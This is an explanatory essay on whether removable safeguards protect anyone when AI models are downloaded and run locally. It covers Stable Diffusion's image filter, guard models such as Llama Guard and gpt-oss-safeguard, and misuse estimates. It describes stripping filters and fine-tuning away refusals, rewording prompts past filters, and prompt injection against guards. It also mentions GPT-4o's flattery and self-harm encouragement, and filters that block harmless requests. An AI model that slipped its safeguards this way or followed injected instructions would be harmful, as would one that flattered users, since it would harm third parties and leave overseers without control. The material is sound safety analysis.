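# Whether removable guardrails matter for open-weight AI models that people run themselves

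## Where a downloaded model's safeguards sit and who controls them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the public can download. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone with the weights and a program to load them can run the model without further contact with the developer that trained it. Some models don't need special hardware. The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes up about 14 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

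"Open-weight" means less than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, and some attach licence conditions. People can still do a lot with the weights alone. The uses of open AI in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) include speech models for te reo Māori, which no company had a commercial reason to build, and a cassava-disease checker that runs on a farmer's phone without a signal.

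A downloaded model's weights do not include most of the safeguards that companies put around their own chatbots to prevent misuse. Some developers publish some of these safeguards as separate software, but the person who runs that software can also turn it off. Where each safeguard sits and who controls its code determine whom it protects and whether anyone deciding whether to release a model should give credit for it.

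### One request by two routes

When someone asks a chatbot on a hosted service how to grow a particular bacterium, the request first passes an account check. The company has at least an email address for the user and can restrict the account. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one tool so that the company could disable it for accounts showing signs of misuse.

The request next goes through a prompt filter, often a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies text as allowed or not. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when such a classifier flags a biology request to its Claude Fable 5, the service hands the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. The company also puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words. The model then produces an answer. An output filter checks that answer, and the service keeps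 logs that software and human reviewers can check for patterns of abuse.

All of those steps run on the company's machines, and the user has access only to a text box. Users can try to write prompts that get around these service-side guardrails but cannot delete them.

When a user sends the same question to a model on a laptop, an inference tool such as Ollama or LM Studio loads the weights and passes the text to the model.

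| Step | Who controls it on the laptop | What the download leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Nobody: there is no account | Any knowledge of who is asking, and the power to ban them |
| Prompt filter | The laptop's owner, who may or may not install one | The company's classifier and the switch to a weaker model |
| System prompt | The owner, who can write it, change it or leave it blank | The company's standing instructions |
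| Model | The owner, who can also retrain it | Nothing at first: learned refusals come with the weights |
| Output filter | The owner, as with the prompt filter | The check on the finished answer |
| Logging | The owner, who can switch it off | Human review, and any view across many users |

When people run a model themselves, the company loses control of the system prompt as well as the filters, though the first loss is less obvious. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicting instructions by giving priority to system messages, then developer messages, user messages, and tool outputs, in that order. On a hosted service, the company writes the system message. A downloaded model keeps the same order of priority because it is in the weights, but the person running the model can now write the system message.

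OpenAI published a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems. It told developers and businesses that some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products.

### Around the model, in its behaviour, or missing from its knowledge

Safeguards can sit in a model's training data, in the model itself, or in filters around it, and the gpt-oss release shows all three. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data so that the models would have less of it to reveal. It then trained the models to decline a wide range of requests. It left the filters around the models to others.

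A filter that runs in software around the model is called a wrapper guardrail, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A tendency to refuse that the model learned in training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too. If the model never acquired certain knowledge, an attacker has no behaviour to switch off and has to supply the missing knowledge.

The important difference between these safeguards is tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo them when one holds the weights. Removing a wrapper guardrail takes almost no effort. Removing refusals takes some further training (fine-tuning), but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning meant to resist tampering. Adding knowledge the model lacks takes more effort. Still, Casper,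 O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process burdensome.

Casper and colleagues call filters, a kind of wrapper guardrail, very valuable to publish alongside a model, but they leave them out of their list of sixteen research problems because anyone with the weights can trivially disable them. Both judgements can be right if the first is about people who keep the filters on and the second is about people who want to remove them.

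### The parties, and a test

Besides the developer, at least four parties have a stake in a running model. The operator runs it and controls the code around it. The end user types the questions, and on a home computer is often the operator too. A third party neither runs nor uses the system but may be harmed through it, like the target of a scam or a faked nude photograph. The fourth is an outsider whose text reaches the model uninvited. For example, if a model reads incoming email, a sender can hide instructions in a message, which is called prompt injection.

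To see which of these people a wrapper guardrail can hold back, one test does most of the work: **a wrapper guardrail can restrain only someone who does not control the code it runs in.**

Relying on security checks in the user's own program was a known weakness long before chatbots. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes servers that do this. In its example, a program logs a user in and then sends the server a change of address. The server doesn't verify the login, so an attacker can delete the login line from the program and still change the address. MITRE's remedy is to repeat every check on the server. That isn't possible with a downloaded model, because no separate server is involved.

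MITRE considers checks on the user's side useful because they give honest users feedback and catch accidental errors early. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, takes a similar view of filters published with open-weight models. It calls them trivial to disable but useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. It also considers them useful to businesses that want ready-made parts for their products.

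The test shows only who can be restrained. People who do not control the code sometimes get past a filter with a cleverly worded prompt. Many people who do control it will leave the safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and their concern is with highly motivated malicious actors.

### Four people with the same download

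A curious adult running a model alone at home is both the operator and the end user. For this person, a filter in the wrapper is a preference, like safe search. It may block things they don't want to see, and they can turn it off whenever they want an unfiltered answer.

When a parent sets up a child's computer, the operator (the parent) and the end user (the child) are different people. The filter can then be effective, provided that the child cannot change the settings or install a second inference tool. Because the same weights are free to download, the computer's account permissions matter as much as the filter does.

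The wrapper is strongest when a firm runs the open-weight model on its own servers and customers use it through a chat window. The guardrails are then as far out of the customers' reach as those of any big AI company. The firm can also rebuild nearly all the safeguards of a hosted model. Most of the advice Anthropic publishes for businesses that build on its hosted models would carry over: make customers sign up for an account, tell them which uses are permitted, suspend repeat offenders, or confine the model to a limited set of prompts. But the firm has to choose to do this, because the developer of a downloaded model has no technical means of forcing it to.

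The firm's guardrails can also protect against the outsider who sends a malicious email, because that person controls none of the firm's code. The curious adult's guardrails can do the same if the home assistant reads email, which gives the owner good reason to keep the filter on. Bengio and colleagues present figures from AI developers on how often an attacker got through within ten tries, for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over that period but was still fairly high at the end.

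A criminal who runs a model on his own machine controls all of the code, so no wrapper guardrail restrains him. He can delete a filter, which then gives no protection to the third parties he harms. Such criminals exist. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and researchers have found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

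### No recall and no central view

A company that hosts its model can reverse a release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, which people were downloading from the hosting platform Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not reverse that release, and had acknowledged in the model card that once the weights were out, it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

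A downloaded model can't be recalled, but platforms can stop hosting it. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though it does little to stop anyone who has already saved a copy or knows where to find one. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but each operator decides whether to install it, and a business that built its product on the old weights keeps the old flaws until it updates.

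The developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. Developers generally can't do any of this with a downloaded model. Researchers who want to weigh the harms of open-weight models against the benefits also find it hard to learn who is using them, or for what. Hidden marks in the weights can help trace where a copy came from, though modifying the model can defeat them.

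The developer's lack of control over a downloaded model can also be a benefit. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists benefits of open weights, including that no data goes back to the provider and that the provider cannot alter or withdraw a model people depend on. A hospital with confidential records might want this independence, but a developer cannot give it to the hospital without also giving it to criminals.

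### How far open-weight models trail

How much the missing guardrails matter depends on what the models can do, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on a general capability index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag is longer if the companies that make closed models had private models at those levels earlier, as they may have. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found an average lag of four months from January 2026 on.

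Open-weight models trail closed models in hacking ability. In July the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model on its cyber tests, was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By October GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that it was six to seven months behind. The two estimates used different tests, so the gap may not have widened. However, the institute had cautioned that its figures could not show whether open-weight models would match the big jump that two closed models made in April.

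Its testers also reported that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and they asked again.

These lags are for the largest models, which do not fit on a laptop. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would take up roughly 600 gigabytes at the compression OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Models that run at home are weaker, but an operator can rent a machine big enough for the largest ones, and the control test gives the same result there.

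Anthropic runs a service-side guardrail for Fable 5 that sends flagged biology requests elsewhere. Ergo matched Fable 5's score on Raschka's index 175 days after Fable 5 reached it, on the day Amazon published Ergo's weights. That gap is a fair measure of how long a service-side guardrail is in place before people can download a comparable model. The index measures general ability, so the match doesn't prove that Ergo is as good at biology. If it is, whoever downloads Ergo decides whether a classifier screens its requests.

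## Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stable Diffusion, one of the first open-weight models to make convincing pictures from text descriptions, came with a filter for explicit images. The company Stability AI announced access for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public on 22 August. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the filter was added to the code only three days before the public release. The filter is a wrapper guardrail in its simplest form, separate software that checks each finished picture.

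### How the filter works

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the word "dog". A filter can therefore represent a banned idea with only a vector made from words and compare a picture's vector with it.

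Once Stable Diffusion has made a picture, CLIP computes the picture's vector, $x$. The filter contains 17 fixed vectors, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, one for each banned concept. It measures how nearly $x$ points in the same direction as each of them:

$$\cos(x, c_i) = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\|x\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Each concept has its own threshold, and if the picture's value exceeds the threshold for any concept, the software shows the user a black rectangle instead.

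Three more vectors stand for "special care" concepts. A match with one of these doesn't block the picture, but it makes the filter stricter about the other 17. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the code, which lowers each of the 17 thresholds by 0.01 after such a match. According to a comment in the code, a stronger filter will also block more harmless pictures.

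### A list that nobody could read

The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were about sex or nudity. The three special-care concepts described children.

The filter had no concept for violence or gore, so it let violent pictures through. These included violent pictures of children, because the special-care rule only tightens a check for sexual content. Sexual content also sometimes got through when the request was worded differently.

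The gap in coverage was a serious problem for honest operators, and children were already among the model's users. Someone building a drawing app for the public could see that the model came with a "safety filter" and reasonably assume that it covered violence. Nothing in the documentation corrected that assumption, so the app's developer had no reason to add a second filter. When asked which concepts the filter contained, its developers didn't point to the list, although a version of it was in an obscure public repository.

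The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had kept the filter's word list secret to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this as a valid aim but thought the drawbacks outweighed it, partly because a hidden list could also conceal political censorship. The secrecy also did little to hinder misuse, because anyone running the model could switch the filter off with a trivial edit, without knowing what was on the list.

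### Misses and false alarms

Later tests confirmed that the filter covered little besides sexual content. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that invited people to hunt for prompts that produce unsafe pictures, found that the filter flagged only 40% of the pictures people had marked unsafe. This was a hard test because the participants were looking for failures, but the result still matters to an operator whose users will do the same. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the filter and other image classifiers on about 10,000 pictures and concluded that most of the older classifiers cover only a few kinds of harm. On average, the classifiers were fairly good at catching sexual and shocking pictures, and much worse at catching hate, harassment and self-harm.

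The filter's false-alarm rate is harder to measure. For *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) prompted the model with dictionary definitions of 26,204 nouns and generated ten pictures for each. The filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%, including some for "system clock". Some of the nouns were sexual, so the false-alarm rate must have been lower.

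The rate was far higher for certain subjects. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the banned concepts. The filter also blocked Boykis's picture of dolphins, for no reason that a user could have discovered. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) used other classifiers to measure how often image models produce inappropriate content, because this one raised too many false alarms.

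### What the interfaces did with it

Most people who run Stable Diffusion at home use an interface that someone else wrote. Each interface's developers decide whether to include the filter, and only some have included it.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for programmers, ran the filter automatically. It still did so in August 2024, according to *ComfyUIにおいてNSFW(不適切な画像)を検出してモザイク処理などする方法* (2024), a Japanese guide to blurring explicit pictures whose author complained about pictures suddenly turning black. ComfyUI, an interface in which users connect the steps of image-making like a flow chart, normally ran no such check, but users could install one. The add-on described in ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI-safety-checker* restores the original filter and makes its sensitivity adjustable.

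The AUTOMATIC1111 web interface, for a long time the best-known way to run the model at home, included the filter as a setting but left it off by default. Its pseudonymous author, AUTOMATIC, later deleted the filter in *remove NSFW filter and its dependency* and referred anyone who still wanted it to the extensions. Fooocus, a simpler interface, instead added optional image censoring in version 2.4.0, with a setting to keep it on permanently, according to its *update_log.md*.

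InvokeAI, another home interface, let users decide whether to use the filter. Its installer asked whether the filter should be on by default, as InvokeAI's *NSFW Checker* explained in November 2022, and by July 2023 users could switch it on or off in the settings. InvokeAI's *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker* acknowledges that the filter sometimes flagged innocent pictures and often missed violent ones, so the team preferred not to call it a "safety checker". The filter also needed 1.2 gigabytes of graphics memory on top of the model's 3.4, so smaller cards could not run both.

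False alarms annoyed people, but there is little evidence that they led to these decisions. AUTOMATIC gave no reason for deleting the filter, noting only that this also removed a software library the filter depended on. InvokeAI listed false alarms as one drawback among several and kept the filter. These projects also lack good figures on how many people left it on. The closest evidence is an InvokeAI developer's comment, in a discussion of a code change, that the filter and the program's watermarking had real uses "even if they aren't used all that frequently". At that point, a bug prevented new installations of InvokeAI from running the filter at all.

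Operators who made pictures for other people were keener on the filter. Stable Diffusion's own server on the chat service Discord banned explicit pictures, and *DiffusionDB* (2022), a large collection of prompts and pictures, describes how the built-in filter blurred any it detected. Replicate, a company that runs models for paying customers, kept a safety checker on for people using later image models through its website, but conceded in *Safety checking* that it could be too restrictive. In May 2024, Livepeer, a video-processing network, added the original Stable Diffusion filter to its image service, turned on by default (rickstaa, *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker*, 2024).

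AI Horde, a service where volunteers lend their computers to generate images for strangers, brought the filter back even though the extra memory it needed could crash some volunteers' machines. Its developer, dbzer0, also announced in *nsfw filter is back* that the service would log certain abusive prompts and flag the accounts and IP addresses that sent them.

The Japanese guide explains the difference well. An unwanted explicit picture is unpleasant when you are alone with your own computer, but it could get you into serious trouble if you have built a web app on ComfyUI that other people use. Those people can't edit the app's code, so the filter can restrain them.

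### Abuse imagery made with open models

Some people run image models at home to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, publishes the most detailed figures. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports the latest count, 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

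These figures don't measure how much material exists. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was 14% higher than the 2024 total, but the number of videos rose by more than the total did. Subtracting the videos suggests that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before climbing again in 2026. A real fall and rebound of that size seems unlikely. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the counts depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts also can't see what offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks.

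Like Casper and colleagues, the IWF reports that offenders favour open models, which it calls the "tool of choice" because they run locally, accept any prompt and have no effective moderation. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models. Offenders had trained some of them on images of real children, including known victims of abuse, so that the models produced likenesses of those children.

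Offenders on some of these forums warn each other not to use cloud services, and certain forums ban anyone who uses them for this purpose. They cite surveillance, stored data and the risk of being traced. So a hosted service's accounts and logs appear to deter offenders independently of its filters.

Real children are the third parties in these cases. A British service helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. By early October 2026, it had received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered pictures, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

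This evidence doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion's filter reduced abuse imagery, because there is no comparison group. Stability AI didn't release an identical model without the filter, and the IWF's figures don't separate images by base model or record whether a filter was ever running. Some people with a passing interest may have given up when the filter returned a black image, and nobody would have counted them.

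How the filter works is better evidence than the IWF's totals. An offender who runs a custom model on his own computer can switch the filter off, whether those totals are rising or falling.

### Filtering the training data instead

Rando and colleagues argued that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably be much more effective than any filter on the output. According to InvokeAI's documentation, the model produced sexual images unprompted because it was trained on pictures gathered from the web.

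For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used an automatic classifier to remove adult images from the data before training. The classifier also removed many ordinary pictures of people by mistake, and users found it harder to get good pictures of people from the new model. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 about two weeks later.

A different group filtered a more recent dataset, *MONET* (2026), in two steps. They first removed 1.29 million images that an earlier safety review of the same web data had flagged. They then ran three classifiers over the rest and dropped any image that at least one of them flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. About 118.6 million images remained, so the two steps removed only 2.1% of the collection. A rule that strict would frustrate home users if it were applied to the images they generate, but losing a few harmless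 pictures from a training set matters much less, provided that they aren't mostly of one subject, as they were for Stability AI.

Leaving explicit images out of the training data is harder to undo than adding a filter, which users can delete. IWF explains that a model which recognises both children and sexual activity can combine the two unless something prevents it. If the training data contains no explicit images, an offender has to add the sexual content through fine-tuning. The custom models on the dark-web forum show that offenders do this and share the results, so the protection is partial. (Whether leaving data out works better for dangerous knowledge in language models is a separate question.) The change also did not affect earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, which people had already downloaded. InvokeAI was still giving advice on version 1.5 in July 2023.

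### Whom the filter protected

The filter most clearly helped users who didn't want to see sexual pictures. Stable Diffusion occasionally produced them even when the user hadn't asked for them, and the filter caught most of them. It protected an app's customers in the same way, as long as the app's operator kept it on. It also gave the operator some protection, since running a public server that provides unfiltered sexual images may be illegal in some places.

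Stable Diffusion's image filter gave customers almost no protection from violent images, and honest operators didn't notice because it was poorly documented. The filter also gave no protection to a child whose photographs an offender had collected, because the offender decided whether it ran on his computer.

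## Guard models published alongside open language models

Meta's Llama Guard family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight language models trained to judge text rather than to chat. They do a similar job to Stable Diffusion's image filter, but their rules are ordinary text that an operator can read and, within limits, rewrite, while people who ran the image filter could not read the list of concepts it blocked. An operator can run either guard model alongside any other model, and neither does anything until the operator's code calls it.

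### From a conversation to a verdict

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) listed four problems with applying existing online comment moderation tools to chatbots. The tools did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers, each enforced one fixed policy, they ran only on their makers' servers, and the small models behind them were less capable than large language models.

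In the researchers' own example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot answers that they should go to the zoo and steal one. To check this exchange, the operator's code goes through four steps:

1. It fills in a template with a numbered list of banned categories, a description of each one, and the conversation. The template also specifies whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's answer.
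2. It passes the template to Llama Guard, which outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the categories that the text violates. The question about tigers is safe. The answer is unsafe, under criminal planning.
3. If the operator wants finer control, the code also reads the probability that Llama Guard gave to "unsafe" as its first word, and compares this score with a threshold.
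4. It acts on the result. It might withhold the answer, show a standard refusal, record the exchange, pass it to a human reviewer, or do nothing.

With a threshold $t$, the rule for flagging a text is:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{policy, conversation}) > t$$

A lower $t$ catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The operator chooses $t$ and decides what happens in the fourth step.

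To train the model, Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and answers. In some training examples, Meta removed the violated category from the template's list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply only the listed categories, so operators can delete any they don't need.

### A fixed list or the operator's own policy

The first Llama Guard had six categories, such as weapons, drugs and self-harm. Later versions use 14 hazards defined by the industry group MLCommons, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Meta hoped using this list would encourage the industry to adopt common standards, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a single safeguard for text and pictures.

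A ready-made list of categories saves the operator work and makes guards easier to compare, but it may not suit a particular product. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests several guards, reproduces the Llama Guard 4 categories, one of which prohibits professional medical, legal or financial advice. If a clinic built an assistant to explain test results, the guard might flag many of the answers the assistant was meant to give. The clinic could delete that category, but it would then need another way to catch dangerous medical advice.

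OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard uses a written policy that the operator supplies instead of a fixed list. The model receives the policy and the content to judge, then returns its reasoning and a conclusion (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and a shopping site could write one about fake reviews. In *CourtGuard*'s set-up, one message sets how much reasoning the model does, another contains the policy, and a third contains the exchange to judge. The operator's code then reads the verdict. OpenAI leaves operators to decide "how, if at all" to use the result.

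OpenAI contrasts this with older classifiers, which are trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, and must be retrained when the rules change. Llama Guard is somewhere in between. Its template includes the policy, and Inan and colleagues had some success with policies that were not used in training, but the model was trained on examples that Meta labelled under its own categories.

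*FinVault* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out financial tasks, ran Llama Guard 4 with the 14 MLCommons hazards but gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy naming six financial risks. One of these risks, bypassing security controls, matters a great deal to a bank but has no heading of its own in the MLCommons list.

gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, and writing one takes work. *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply its own to test the model. Any accuracy figure for the model therefore depends partly on the policy used, and an operator who writes a vague one may get worse results. OpenAI later published some ready-made policies. The set in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) is meant for products that teenagers use.

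The flexibility has other drawbacks. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the text that needs a closer look.

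Memory is a more basic problem on a home computer. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b and about as large, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold the chat model or the guard, but not both. This hardly matters for a company with its own servers.

The written reasoning helps operators find out why a policy isn't working, but it doesn't prove that a verdict is right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can misstate the operator's policy. The text under review may also contain instructions aimed at the guard. One test measured whether a user's message could make the model output "access granted" when its system message forbade this. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard followed the system message 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers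 this weakness less important in a model that isn't meant for chatting with users, but it is relevant to operators who use the guard to screen strangers' messages.

### How accurate the guards are

Developers of guards often test their own products, so outside tests are more useful. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom works for a company that sells guards, compared 33 guards and general-purpose models from 17 developers. The tests used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless answers.

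| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |

Because the test used only 300 harmless prompts, a guard that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline text and did not test on real traffic. False alarms are probably more common in real traffic, where a novelist might ask about poisons.

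Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, catches more or fewer harmful requests depending on the operator's settings. It labels some text "Controversial", which the strict setting treats as harmful and the loose setting does not. Waibl and colleagues used the strict setting, and the model caught 94.9% of harmful requests. It would have caught 82.3% with the loose setting.

Llama Guard 4's detection rate varied widely by subject. It caught about 87% of requests involving physical harm or harm to minors, but only half of those involving scams and other manipulation, and 42% of those involving hate speech. It also missed more than half of the requests about plagiarism, spam and similar dishonesty, which the 14 MLCommons hazards mostly don't cover. Hate speech is one of those hazards, so gaps in the list can't explain the low rate for it.

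The guards look worse in other tests. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing test sets, including some on everyday morality and on subtle insults against groups. Guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful items when these fell outside the hazards the guards cover. Llama 3.1 8B, the chat model that Meta had turned into Llama Guard 3, raised the most false alarms, flagging 85% of the harmless items.

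*RealGuard* (2026), by the developers of a rival guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 detected 63.6% of harmful requests and 52.5% of harmful answers. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard both had considerably higher precision (the share of flagged content that was harmful) than recall (the share of harmful content that they flagged).

In OpenAI's own headline results, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% accuracy and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model got every policy right, so accuracy can be low even when a model judges most individual policies correctly. For example, a model that judged each of eight policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right only 43% of the time. On a simpler public test, both sizes scored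 82.9% on F1, a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms.

Detection rates also overstate what a guard adds to a model that already refuses some requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guards, including Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, are weakest on the harmful requests that the model would answer.

### A million requests

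Most real requests are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 0.5% of them are harmful. Its guard catches 85% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. These numbers are made up, but the guard's accuracy is within the range Waibl and colleagues measured.

The guard blocks 4,250 of the 5,000 harmful requests and misses 750. It also blocks 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless requests, nearly five for every harmful one it blocks.

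In general, if a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and the guard has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of blocked requests that are actually harmful is:

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

The guard's result for this service is 17.6%, but it would get more than 99% on Waibl and colleagues' test requests, most of which are harmful. An operator who reads only the benchmark result could overestimate how well the guard would work on this service.

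The outcome depends heavily on the guard's measured accuracy. At Llama Guard 4's rates for requests, the service would stop 3,520 harmful requests and block 19,900 harmless ones. At gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's rates, it would stop 4,450 harmful requests and could block anywhere from none to about 12,900 harmless ones, because that guard's measured false-positive rate of zero is uncertain.

### Misuse that never reaches a guard

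So far, every request has gone through the guard. With open-weight models, some operators remove it or never install it. Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests that come from these operators. The guard then blocks this share of all harmful requests:

$$0.85(1-h)$$

The table applies this to the 5,000 harmful requests, now spread across many operators. It assumes nearly all the harmless requests still go through a guard.

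| $h$ | Harmful requests blocked | Share of all harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one | Share that a perfect guard would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,250 | 85% | 4.7 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3,825 | 76.5% | 5.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2,125 | 42.5% | 9.4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 425 | 8.5% | 47 | 10% |

The guard is still a strong protection when $h$ is 0.1, and making it more accurate is worthwhile. When $h$ is 0.9, even a perfect guard would stop only a tenth of the harmful requests. Honest users would face as many false alarms as they do when $h$ is 0.1, for much less benefit.

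$h$ can be high even if few operators remove the guard. If only 2% remove it, but they include most of the people who want to misuse the model, $h$ could be 0.9. A survey showing that most businesses use guard models would be good news for their customers, but it wouldn't show that $h$ is low.

The value of $h$ also depends on the kind of harm. If a school runs a homework assistant on its own server and keeps the guard, $h$ is zero for misuse by its pupils through that assistant. For offenders who train custom image models on their own computers, the equivalent figure must be close to 1. An average across all misuse would not describe either case, and it would give a request for a rude joke the same weight as a request involving a serious crime.

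Nobody has measured $h$ well, because developers can't see how people use a downloaded model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, suggests using indirect evidence, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted services and the modified copies that people share on public platforms.

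Both kinds of evidence have gaps. Abuse on a hosted service reveals little about people who avoid hosted services for fear of being caught. Modified copies show what people offer for download, but not how many harmful requests those copies receive.

Adoption figures for guard models would help only a little, because one downloaded guard might screen millions of requests or sit unused. Even if someone runs it, their code might not act on its verdicts. OpenAI named the chat service Discord and the companies SafetyKit and Tomoro among the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard. This shows that some organisations with safety staff are interested in guards, but they aren't the operators people worry about most.

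The disagreement over guards is therefore mostly about $h$. Someone thinking of businesses and their customers will assume $h$ is low and see guards as a major protection, while someone thinking of determined criminals will assume it is close to 1 and see guards as almost useless. Better accuracy tests can't settle the disagreement, because they measure only what happens when the guard is running.

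### What false alarms cost

The effect of the 19,900 false alarms depends on what the operator's code does when the guard flags something. If it blocks the request, thousands of people don't get an answer to a legitimate question. If it sends every flagged item to human reviewers, reading all 24,150 would take them about 400 hours at a minute each. If it only logs the flags, users barely notice, but the harmful answers also get through.

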